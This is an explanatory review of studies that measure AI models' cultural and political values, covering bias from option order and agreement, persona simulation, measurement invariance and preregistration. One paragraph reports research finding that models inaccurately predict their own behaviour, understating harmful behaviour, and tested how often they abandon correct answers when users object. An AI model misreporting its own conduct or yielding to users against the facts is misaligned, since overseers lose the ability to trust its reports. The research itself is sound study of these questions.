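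Models can match a country's values more closely when they are given more specific information about its people. Abels and colleagues found that naming a country moved a model only part of the way toward that country on the cultural map. They got lower errors when they described the values of real respondents from the country, based on their survey answers. The improvement was largest for underrepresented countries such as Ghana. However, this method can't be used for populations that nobody has surveyed.

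### Whose values are closest to a model's?

Research on demographic groups has concentrated on the United States. According to Wang's summary, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with human feedback gave answers closest to those of wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) also compared models with people to see which groups they most resembled, using 50,116 Europeans and Israelis and ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They didn't tell the models to imitate anyone, so their results describe the models' default answers.

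Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times and kept its most common answer. To score a model against one person on one question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of answer options and subtracted the result from 1. On a five-point question, a model that answers 2 when the person answers 4 scores 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. They averaged these scores over the questions that every model had answered. Comparing the model with individual people avoids the mismatch in the study by Khan and colleagues. The table shows the gaps between some groups, averaged over the ten models, and the equivalent gaps on a five-point question.

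| Closer to the models | Further away | Gap in score | Steps on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most comfortable with their household income | People least comfortable with it | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

The models were also closer to people with more education and to people with white-collar jobs. Together with the income gap, these gaps show the models closer to people of higher social class, which agrees with the earlier American result, but all three are modest. The gap between men and women is tiny. On average the models were furthest from the youngest and oldest people, but this varied by model.

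Differences between religions are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't adjust for country. Eastern Orthodox respondents live largely in countries such as Bulgaria, where people in general may be further from the models. Wightman and colleagues also suggest that questions about gender equality and homosexuality could explain some of the differences. A few such questions could make a model look distant from Muslims in general when the two disagree mostly about one topic.

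The overall scores are less informative than the gaps between groups, because a model that always chooses the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.745, and Mistral Large was second, at 0.708, but both tended to choose the middle. Wightman and colleagues checked whether groups that give more extreme answers simply score lower, and concluded that this does not explain their main findings.

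Country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in individual people's scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 demographic variables explained together. Giving every country the same demographic mix barely reduced the differences between countries. But on 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most models, so whether country explains more than demographics depends on what researchers count as a value.

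The study used only English prompts and one wording of each question. The gaps between groups were similar across models, so they may well be similar with other wordings, but a gap as small as 0.010 could easily change.

### Can a model imitate a demographic group?

A model whose own answers are closest to those of educated people might still predict what others would say. To test this, researchers have to specify the group in the prompt, and the results so far are poor. In Wang's study, the models received up to 20 facts about each respondent, but the median correlation between real and simulated answers within a country was at most 0.028. A simple regression on five demographic variables reached 0.210. In a repeated run with Qwen, 95% of the variation in its answers within countries was random, so the personal details had almost no stable effect.

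These models were small, and Abels and colleagues found that demographic prompts tend to work better with larger ones, so current large models probably do better. Predicting individuals is difficult in any case. *SocioBench* (2025), which covers about 480,000 people in over 30 countries, reports an accuracy of 30% to 40%. No method could get close to 100% from facts such as age, job and religion, because people who share them still disagree about many things.

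Group averages should be easier, but a model can get the difference between two groups right by accident. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compares simulated younger and older people in four European countries with survey data. DeepSeek underestimated the loneliness of both age groups, but in France and Italy it did so by similar amounts, so the gap between them was close to the survey's. Stating a person's age did not consistently make the group averages more accurate. Even when the average for each question is accurate, the simulated answers to different questions may not be related in the way real people's answers are. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found that two common methods failed to reproduce these relationships.

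### Why do models shrink some differences and exaggerate others?

Models underestimate the differences between societies but usually exaggerate those between American partisans. Argyle and colleagues' 2023 study with GPT-3 made simulated American voters look promising, but Cummins later found that such results depend heavily on the specification. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated averages resembled the real ones, but the simulated groups were more partisan than real people. The gaps were also too large in the partisan multiverse described earlier.

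Some of the exaggeration comes from how researchers write personas. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies. Following earlier work, they wrote that a person hates anything they rated 10 or below out of 100 and loves anything they rated 90 or above. The simulated people then shared posts and followed one another on a Twitter-like platform, where they split almost completely by party. When Michailidis and colleagues removed a few explicitly partisan statements from the personas, ties between the parties came close to the level in real Twitter networks. Adding non-political interests didn't reduce polarization. The researchers suggest that a survey answer the respondent hardly cared about becomes a constant instruction once it is in the prompt.

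A model could make both errors by giving every member of a group the group's most common answer. This exaggerates the difference between two groups when their majorities disagree. If 60% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's favor a policy, the simulated figures are 100% and 0%, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. When the majorities agree, the difference disappears. If 90% of people in one society and 60% in another accept some behavior, the model answers yes for everyone in both, and the 30-point gap is lost.

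This fits findings from simulations of Americans. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated publics are more polarized between parties than real ones and less varied within each party. Adding noise to the answers did not fix this, but giving simulated people in the same party stable differences from one another helped.

It can't fully explain the results for everyday norms, because Eriksson and colleagues asked for a society's average rating, to two decimal places, rather than one person's answer. The models may have learned too little about each society's norms to move far from a general estimate. Differences between American parties are much easier to reproduce, since people constantly write about them, often in exaggerated terms. The better results for religion, kissing and flirting would also make sense if models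 learn mainly the differences that people write about.

Method might also explain part of the contrast, because studies of partisans usually ask a model to play a person, while Eriksson and colleagues asked it to estimate an average. But method can't be the only reason models make opposite errors, because the four models in the study of everyday norms made both errors with a single prompt and scale. They exaggerated the differences between scenarios by 33% to 58% and shrank those between societies by more than half. A direct test would use the same prompt to ask about Democrats and Republicans.

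## Can a result that survives every check still be an artifact?

Researchers usually test a result by rewording the question, switching the language or trying another distance measure, then seeing whether the result holds. These checks expose errors that depend on what was changed, but they miss any error that stays the same throughout, just as moving a kitchen scale from room to room won't reveal that it reads 50 grams too heavy.

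For a comparison of two models, A and B,

$$\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = (v_A - v_B) + (b_A - b_B) + \text{noise}$$

where *v* is the value the study wants to measure and *b* is a constant bias in how the model answers. More wordings, items and repeats shrink the noise but do nothing about *b*. The bias drops out only if it is the same for both models, or if the researchers design the study so that it pushes half of the answers in each direction. Measures of repeatability can't detect it either. Even a generalizability coefficient counts a bias that appears under every condition as part of the model's stable score.

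### A ranking that held across roles, themes and languages

Didenko and colleagues built GYROval to test whether models keep their rank when the testing conditions change. Its 224 scenarios combine seven themes, four roles and eight facets of value, such as autonomy and skepticism. In each scenario, the model chooses between two reasonable courses of action. A model's score on one axis is its share of emancipative answers, which favor personal choice and equality over obedience, and its score on the other is its share of secular answers. Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

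Across both axes, models gave the counted answer (emancipative or secular) 79.7% of the time when judging someone else's behavior, but 57.3% when acting as an agent. The themes differed almost as much, from 75.6% for family to 54.9% for science. The rank order was steadier than these percentages. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings under different conditions, and all eight correlations are higher than random rankings would produce.

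| What changed | Number of conditions | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language | 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The correlations for roles are lower partly because each role has only 28 scenarios per axis. Even if the models were perfectly stable, the correlations would reach only about 0.80 on the emancipative axis and 0.56 on the secular one. The ranking is most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on the secular axis when its role changed.

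None of these tests changed the order of the two options, which was the same for every model and run. When Didenko and colleagues later classified the items by their wording, they could identify the counted answer in 141 of them, and it came second in 129 of those. The second option was also slightly longer on average (73 characters against 68) and more hedged.

As a result, the score is hard to distinguish from the rate at which models pick the second option. The two averages differ by no more than 0.006 for any role. The gap would probably be larger if the counted answer came first in about one item in twelve, as the classification suggests, so it may come first even less often.

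### Two models with identical values

Suppose Models A and B have the same values, but B is 10 percentage points more likely to choose the second option. The counted answer is second in 91.5% of the items and first in 8.5%, so this bias adds about 0.08 to B's score (0.10 × (0.915 − 0.085)). The numbers in this table are invented.

| Role | Model A | Model B | Either model, averaged over both option orders |
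|---|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Acting as an agent | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Choosing for someone | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Judging someone | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The levels change by 0.25 between roles, but B ranks above A in all four. B would also rank higher across themes and temperatures, and in a Russian translation that kept the options in the same order. B would rank higher in all of these checks even if it were really 5 points less emancipative than A.

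Position preferences of this size do exist. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models choose between their own earlier answer to a dilemma and a prewritten one, in both orders. All 18 configurations (models with particular settings) that qualified for the test had a significant position preference. Ten favored the first option, by up to 16 points above an even split, and eight favored the second, by up to 11 points. Those extremes are 27 points apart, nearly as far as the highest and lowest scores in GYROval, which are 29 points apart. But *STONIC* used a different task and mostly different models, so its figures can't correct GYROval's ranking.

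Option position can't explain all of GYROval's results. A model that responded only to position would get the same score in every role, and the real models' scores clearly differed between roles. Claude's place at the top of both axes is harder to interpret, because either a strong preference for the second option or values that are both secular and emancipative would put a model there.

Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to retest some models with the options in both orders. They found no substantial order effect in a pilot study, but they have no record of how many items or models it covered. They could have tested both orders from the start without running more queries. They asked every question at least 30 times in the same order, and for a typical model the repeats agreed about 99.5% of the time. Fifteen repeats in each order would have been much more informative.

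They also predicted the answers of four open-weight models from the models' internal activity, and reversed between 50% and 100% of the answers by altering that activity. They see this as strong support for the benchmark's validity. But the internal pattern that separates emancipative from obedient answers will also mostly separate second options from first ones, so this test doesn't establish whether the pattern represents a value or an option's position either.

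### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Psychologists deal with constant answering habits by reversing some items. An anxious person will agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this idea to 56 models and 20,993 people, starting with a 300-item personality questionnaire.

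They split each respondent's answers into a trait and a bias. If *F* is the average answer to the ordinary items, *R* the average answer to the reversed ones and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then

$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

On a five-point scale, a person who averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only ordinary items would give both a 4 and make them look equally anxious.

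People with high averages on the ordinary items tended to have low averages on the reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five personality traits. For the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Some models tended to agree with both kinds of item, and others tended to reject both. Meyer and colleagues estimate that this bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

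Because the bias runs in both directions, models with different answering habits can appear to have different values. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise reports that some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no". People lean toward agreement, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect.

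The bias can also make a poor questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments, five for personality and 24 for risk-taking, including some choice tasks such as lotteries. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, far above the usual minimum, when almost all the items ran in the same direction, but fell to around zero or below when about half were reversed. Across the instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with how well the items agreed.

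High alphas are therefore weak evidence unless the items are balanced. *MindShift* (2025) reports alphas of around 0.8 for models on the MMPI, a clinical personality questionnaire, and treats them as support for its validity. It also reports that when the prompt described a psychological tendency, the scores of large models moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. This is evidence that a model can play a character described to it, but not that it has a character of its own.

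The bias itself appeared in all ten conditions of a robustness test by Meyer and colleagues, who varied how they extracted the answers, whether the model could see earlier questions and which way the scale ran. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't remove the bias, because a model that favors one end will then lean the other way on all the items, and its answers will still agree with each other. Reversing it for half of the items might work, but Meyer and colleagues haven't tested that.

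Newer and larger models are only partly better. Among open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell slightly with size, but the drop was not significant. The ten commercial models averaged 0.23 on a measure of bias across several instruments, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. Even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles on ordinary and reversed items.

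These results come from tests of personality and risk, so the percentages may not apply to cultural values. They also describe differences between models, not where models stand as a group, so they don't undermine a lean that most models share. On the cultural map, a bias toward the last option also happens to partly cancel out. The trusting answer comes first in its question, while the most tolerant answer about homosexuality is the last number on a ten-point scale. A model that always prefers the last option will therefore look less self-expressive on the trust question and more self-expressive on the one about homosexuality.

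GYROval has almost no such balance. Didenko and colleagues argue that Meyer's method doesn't apply to their benchmark, because moving an option doesn't reverse an item's meaning. But Meyer and colleagues do treat moving an option as a reversal when the items are lotteries. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that always picks B will appear risk-seeking. The same reasoning seems to apply to GYROval, where the emancipative answer is nearly always second.

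### Human averages with unhuman links between answers

Suppose half of a population accepts divorce, half accepts abortion, and the two answers correlate at 0.3. Then 32.5% of people accept both. A model that accepts both in 50% of its runs and neither in the rest would still match the population's average on each question.

Libovický measured mismatches like this one with what he calls self-correlation distance. He calculated the correlation between every pair of his 143 questions, across people in the survey data and across repeated conversations with each model. The distance measures how much two of the resulting sets of correlations differ. It ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran) between human populations, and from 1.17 to 2.13 between the models and Americans.

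In the setup where Mistral's average answers were closest to Americans', its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, much larger than the distance between any two of the human populations. Its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80 compared with about 1.66 for people. Across all setups, a closer match on averages tended to go with a worse match on correlations.

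The method may have strengthened these links, because Libovický put the whole questionnaire into a single conversation, where a model could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. It's also unclear whether repeated conversations with one model should vary as different people do. They don't need to if the claim is about the model's own values, but when a researcher wants the model to stand in for a population, the links matter as much as the averages.

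A model could reproduce humanlike links between answers without understanding how people's values fit together. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) had three recent models fill in people's missing answers to two surveys about new kinds of vehicles. They compared the models with a simple program that picks the answer whose text most resembles one of the person's known answers. The models usually did better, but on one survey they did no better than the program when given only a fifth of each person's answers. Matching similar wording can therefore reproduce some of the patterns in people's answers without any knowledge of the topic.

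### Do a few dimensions predict the rest?

Researchers often test a model on a few topics and then describe it as aligned with a whole culture. To test whether this inference is sound, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

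With few dimensions, the agreement was close to chance, both for the human country scores and for answers from five models that Khan and colleagues had told to imitate people from those countries. The failure is therefore not specific to language models. Knowing that a country is individualist tells us little about its scores on Hofstede's other dimensions, so knowing that a model resembles the country on individualism can't tell us much about whether it does on the others.

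Agreement rose above 0.8 when the sets included most of the dimensions, but this isn't evidence that some dimensions predict others, because a set of five shares five of its six dimensions with the full set. The result for models is also hard to interpret because each model imitated only 13 of the 65 countries, so some of the groups may reflect which model gave the answers. The human result alone is enough to support the main warning.

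### Do survey answers predict choices?

Someone who reads that a model values tradition will probably expect traditional advice from it. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of expectation with ten models, five American and five Chinese, and 47 people from the United States. All of them completed a questionnaire on Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and then chose between actions in dilemmas taken from Reddit, where each action represented one of the values.

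The two sets of value scores correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation covers just ten values, so the difference between the two correlations means little.

Choices in the dilemmas may also reflect something besides values. All ten models made choices with nearly identical value profiles (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), and the average human profile matched theirs at 0.99. Huang and colleagues interpret the similarity between models as a convergence of values, but it could also mean that the actions written for some values were better advice. If the hedonistic answer to a question about debt is usually foolish, almost everyone will avoid it, however much they value pleasure. Huang and colleagues got very similar results with five wordings of the prompt, but all five offered the same actions, so this check couldn't reveal a problem with the actions themselves.

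Ratings predict choices better when both concern the same options. Chetvergov and colleagues had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time and then choose between them. In all 17 configurations with enough usable data, models tended to choose the response they had rated higher. The median configuration did so about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, and ten configurations met every criterion the researchers set.

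The link weakened when the models wrote their own answers. The ranking of a model's ten values correlated at 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free text. Didenko and colleagues report a correlation of just 0.04 between a 40-item values questionnaire and free-text answers in the same study. The free-text figures are less certain because software inferred the values from the writing and found too few to meet the study's own standard.

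Asking a model what it would do works even less well. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) had models predict their own behavior in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.04, or 0.09 when the question described a conflict between values. The average behavior of the other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. None of the tests concerned cultural values, and many concerned harmful behavior, which models tended to understate. That problem may be smaller for questions about family or religion.

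A gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its choices doesn't show that it lacks values, because people have a similar gap. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants' questionnaire answers only weakly matched their priorities in concrete situations, and these priorities could reverse from one topic to another. General questionnaires seem to be a poor guide to specific choices for both people and models. A company that wants to know how a model will advise users about arranged marriage should test it with requests for such advice.

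### Do the human scores mean the same in every country?

Any comparison between a model and a country also relies on the human scores. If a question works differently in different countries, a study can pick the wrong country as the closest match even if it measures the model perfectly, and changing the prompt would not reveal the mistake.

Survey researchers call the property they need measurement invariance. People with the same attitude should give the same answers on average, wherever they live. In a common statistical model, someone in country *c* with attitude $\theta$ answers an item as

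$$x = \tau_c + \lambda_c\,\theta + \varepsilon$$

where $\tau_c$ is the country's starting level, $\lambda_c$ is how strongly the answer reflects the attitude, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Average scores are comparable if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the same everywhere. The map's question about signing petitions shows how this can fail. Where signing one is dangerous, people who care about political participation as much as Swedes do will still sign less often. The map will then place them too far toward survival values.

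Welzel, one of the map's creators, thinks researchers overstate this problem. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary of the dispute, he and several others consider strict invariance too demanding a condition for comparing countries, while Meuleman and colleagues argue that violating it distorts the conclusions.

One argument on Welzel's side is that two countries might fail a test of invariance even though their people understand the questions in the same way. The test checks whether items are related in the same way in each country, but two answers can't correlate strongly if one is much rarer than the other. If 2% of people in one country accept homosexuality and 30% accept abortion, the correlation can't exceed 0.22, even if everyone who accepts the first also accepts the second. If the figures in another country are 50% and 60%, it can reach 0.82. Another argument is that national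 scores relate to other things as theory predicts. For example, more democratic countries tend to score higher on self-expression.

The critics have reasonable answers to both. Some statistical models are designed for categorical answers and can allow for rare ones, so researchers can check whether arithmetic is the cause. A distorted score can also produce the relationship that theory predicts. If people sign fewer petitions where signing is dangerous, petition signing will correlate with democracy whether or not attitudes do.

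The evidence on Welzel's own index of emancipative values, which GYROval's emancipative axis follows, supports the critics. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Sokolov that found the index was not invariant across countries or cultural zones. Only its pro-choice part, which covers attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality, was comparable between countries. The other scores can still be useful, but treating them as exact positions assumes a comparability that the data contradict.

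Hofstede's scores are in a weaker position, because the items on the scales that Gerlach and Eriksson tested were barely correlated with each other, if at all. Asking whether a scale measures the same thing in every country makes little sense if it doesn't clearly measure any single thing. The new country scores didn't match the official ones well either, which weakens the defense that Hofstede meant the scales to describe countries rather than individuals.

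How much this matters depends on the claim. A comparison of two models on the same items doesn't need human scores. The claim that a model accepts abortion or homosexuality more readily than people in most countries relies on the questions that seem the most comparable. Claims about which country a model is closest to are much riskier, because they usually combine many questions, and a small distortion in one country's scores can change which country ranks closest.

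## How much of the published work can be checked, and what does preregistration add?

Didenko and colleagues published every GYROval scenario and a script that repeats their audit of the items, so anyone can confirm that the counted answer usually comes second. They did not publish the models' answers, so outsiders can't test whether models scored lower on the 12 items where the counted answer comes first.

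### What the studies report

Of the 25 publications that Libovický lists, ten appear to rest on one answer per question for each prompt, either a single random sample or the most likely answer. This is less of a weakness in some cases, since Tao and colleagues, who are among the ten, averaged over ten wordings of the prompt. For eight of the 25, the decoding method is uncertain. Libovický put a question mark beside seven and marked the other as "not specified". These counts are approximate because the list may contain small errors. For example, it gives 100 answers per question for Atari and colleagues, who collected 1,000.

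Evidence of repeatability is also scarce. Besides the noise-to-signal ratio, the 14 instruments that Didenko and colleagues reviewed came with only two repeatability statistics. David Rozado's study of political tests found that results typically varied by about 8% when a model took the same test ten times. Kovač and colleagues measured whether models keep their rank order on Schwartz's values when told to play different people, and found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.50.

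This strict count excludes some instruments that came with confidence intervals or Cronbach's alpha. A high alpha doesn't show that a second run would give the same scores. For CDEval, a widely used benchmark, researchers asked GPT-4 each question once and simply asserted that its answers were stable.

Nobody appears to have re-run a representative sample of these studies, so there is no replication rate to compare with psychology's 36%. Researchers have retested individual claims, as Nguyen and Ahmad did with the cultural map. But people tend to retest findings that are famous or that they already doubt, so we can't infer much about the rest of the literature from these retests.

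The closest thing to a reproducibility rate comes from software engineering. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with usable code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. Angermeir and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

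Five studies are too few for a reliable rate, and they tested how well models work with code, which has little to do with values. The attrition is more informative, since 64 of the 69 studies dropped out before anyone could compare results. Surveys should be easier to repeat, because a second team needs little more than the questionnaire, the prompt and the scoring rule.

### What goes into a preregistration

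Standard preregistration forms cover the hypothesis, the main outcome, the analysis, the exclusions and the sample size. Vaccaro proposes a template that adds details specific to AI models. Researchers give the exact version ("gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4"), the settings and the date of access, since a company may change a model without changing its name. They include every prompt word for word. They also state whether they will retry refusals, drop them or count them as a separate category, and which result would support the hypothesis. If another model will score the answers, they give its version and instructions too.

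The most unusual field is the pilot history, which lists how many wordings the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Readers should know if the researchers tried fifteen wordings and kept the one that gave the result they expected, even though trying that many is not misconduct. The template also allows plans with several stages, as long as the researchers fix the rules for moving between them beforehand, such as a rule to switch to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right.

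### A draft for one claim

Segerer read DeepSeek's low ratings of power and achievement as a sign that Chinese-made models give more collectivist answers than American-made ones, but a much larger comparison found little difference. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from each country 19 questions from the World Values Survey and a 36-item questionnaire about morality. Both groups answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, the Chinese models leaned slightly less toward Americans than the American models did, but this difference was only a tenth of the size of the lean itself (0.03 against 0.30). The moral questionnaire showed no sign of a difference.

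That study also shows problems that a plan has to address. Five models refused at least one World Values Survey question in all 20 repeats, so Haslett and colleagues had to leave them out of the main analysis of that survey. The ten American models came from only four developers. The average Chinese answers to the moral questionnaire were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so similarity to Chinese respondents is a poor measure of collectivism.

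The choice of outcome matters just as much. Hu and colleagues compared American and Chinese models on 18 measures for which psychologists have predictions about Americans and East Asians. The difference between the models matched the human pattern on seven. They reported all 18, but someone who chose a measure after seeing the results could have published any of the seven as a confirmation. Khan and colleagues also warn that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture.

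A short preregistration might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | When asked in English with no country named, models from Chinese developers choose the group-oriented action more often than models from American developers do. |
| Models | The most capable generally available model from each of six Chinese developers (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu) and six American ones (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI), with exact versions and access dates |
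| Settings | Default temperature and reasoning effort, no system prompt, no web search |
| Items | 60 new dilemmas, each with two reasonable actions, one favoring the individual and one favoring the family or group. A Chinese and an American coder must independently agree on which is which. |
| Prompts | Three wordings, attached in full, with the actions in both orders and five repeats of each version (1,800 answers per model) |
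| Pilot history | All wordings and models tried so far, with the results. No dilemma from the pilot enters the main study. |
| Refusals | Ask up to two more times, then record a refusal. If any model refuses a dilemma in more than half of its 30 runs, drop that dilemma for every model. If fewer than 40 dilemmas remain, give no verdict. |
| Primary outcome | Average percentage of group-oriented choices for the Chinese developers, minus the same average for the American ones |
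| Test | One-sided permutation test with the developer as the unit (924 possible labelings) |
| Decision rule | *Supported* if the difference is at least 10 points and p < 0.05. *No sizable difference* if the upper end of the 90% interval, calculated from the 12 developers' averages, is below 10 points. *Undecided* otherwise. |
| Exploratory | Chinese-language prompts, individual models, and free-text advice on the ten dilemmas from Jeripity Venkata |
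| Sharing | All raw answers, the dilemmas and the code |

The decision rule includes "undecided" because a study with 12 developers will often be inconclusive. Scores for the 20 models in GYROval spanned 28.8 percentage points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 8 points. If developers from the same country differ this much on the new dilemmas, the difference between the two averages will have a standard error of about 4.5 points. A true difference of 15 points would then count as supported about 85% of the time, but a true difference of 10 points only about half the time. If there were no true difference, the result would be "no sizable difference" about two-thirds of the time and "undecided" in most other cases.

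More repeats would barely change these figures, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having so few developers.

### The debate among language researchers

In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration. They argued that preregistration would separate exploratory work, which generates hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests them. In their experience, it adds little work because researchers have to describe their methods eventually.

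Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One worry is that if registered papers become more prestigious, supervisors will steer students toward safe hypotheses. Another is that researchers might register an idea just to claim it, which could discourage a second team from doing the same study and so prevent an independent replication. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that a registration can stay private until the study is finished. Søgaard and colleagues also argue that one success shows that a technique can work, but negative results are harder to establish because a technique that fails once might still work.

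This last argument applies to only some claims about values. A failed attempt to make a model imitate Jordanians doesn't show that no prompt could do it. But the claim in the draft is about an average difference between two groups, and a study can estimate a difference near zero as precisely as a large one.

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that journals and conferences should require preregistration only for confirmatory research where mistakes would have serious consequences. They think researchers correct errors in other work quickly because experiments are easy to repeat. This is doubtful for research on models' values, where Sun and Wang had to retest the results of Lu and colleagues without the original questions. Mistakes in this research may also have serious consequences. Didenko and colleagues describe governments that increasingly judge foreign models by whether they follow foreign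 norms, and that pay for national alternatives. A false claim about Chinese or American models could influence these decisions, so at least some of this research seems to meet Søgaard and colleagues' condition.

### What happened in psychology

The best evidence that registration changes published results comes from registered reports. Reviewers assess the plan for these studies before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

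Some of this gap may exist because researchers use registered reports mainly for doubtful hypotheses, which would fail more often even if nobody hid negative results. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap, but their comparison can't show how much.

The evidence for preregistration without prior review is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons that combined registered studies with and without prior review. In one, 64% of the registered studies had positive results, against 79% of the others, and the median effect was less than half as large (0.16 against 0.36). In the other, 48% of the registered studies and 66% of the others had positive results. But the paper's own comparison did not find fewer positive results among preregistered studies. An unreviewed plan can be so vague that it rules out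 very little, which might explain the inconsistency.

Psychology also offers some evidence that registered work needn't be less original. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and found no difference in creativity or novelty. These ratings don't cover projects that nobody started because they would have been hard to register.

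### What if researchers run the study first?

The most serious practical problem with preregistering a study of language models is that the study can be over in minutes. John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because nothing else limits how many versions researchers try. As a precedent, researchers now widely register reviews of existing research, even though anyone can redo the analysis at almost no cost.

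That answers Horton's argument but doesn't prevent cheating. A psychologist who has already tested 500 people leaves traces such as payments and ethics approvals, but someone who has asked a model 1,800 questions can write the supposed plan the same evening. Vaccaro's template requires a statement that data collection has not begun, which makes lying riskier, but readers can't easily verify the statement.

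Researchers can avoid the problem by registering predictions about models that don't exist yet. The draft could specify the next major model that each of the 12 developers releases after the registration date. Nobody outside those companies could run the study early. The dilemmas would have to stay private until those models are released, so that no developer could train on them.

Such predictions can still be too easy. A developer's next model will probably resemble its last one, so a researcher who has tested the current models already has a good idea of the results. Eriksson and colleagues were in this position when they preregistered their predictions about everyday norms. Predicting a number, such as a difference of 10 to 20 points, is a harder test than predicting only a direction.

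As a safeguard, machine learning researchers hold back part of their data until the end. Researchers studying models' values could likewise adjust their prompts on half of the dilemmas and use the other half only once. But held-back data doesn't stop a researcher from choosing the question that makes the results look better, as Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) show in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. In earlier work on social media posts, a model was almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least ten shares, but it explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. Hofman and colleagues therefore propose registering twice, once before building the model and again before opening the held-back data. In a values study, the first plan could fix the hypothesis and the scoring, and the second could fix the final prompts.

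Vaccaro points out that publishing the code lets others repeat the analysis the researchers reported, but doesn't reveal the ones they tried and abandoned.

### Withdrawn models and useful accidents

Even a study with an honest, detailed plan can become impossible to repeat if its models are withdrawn. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) replicates a study that used three versions of GPT, all of which OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown in 2026. For that reason, it also tested whether the findings hold for other kinds of model. Nine of the 25 publications in Libovický's table used no open-source models, so repeating them depends entirely on companies keeping old versions available.

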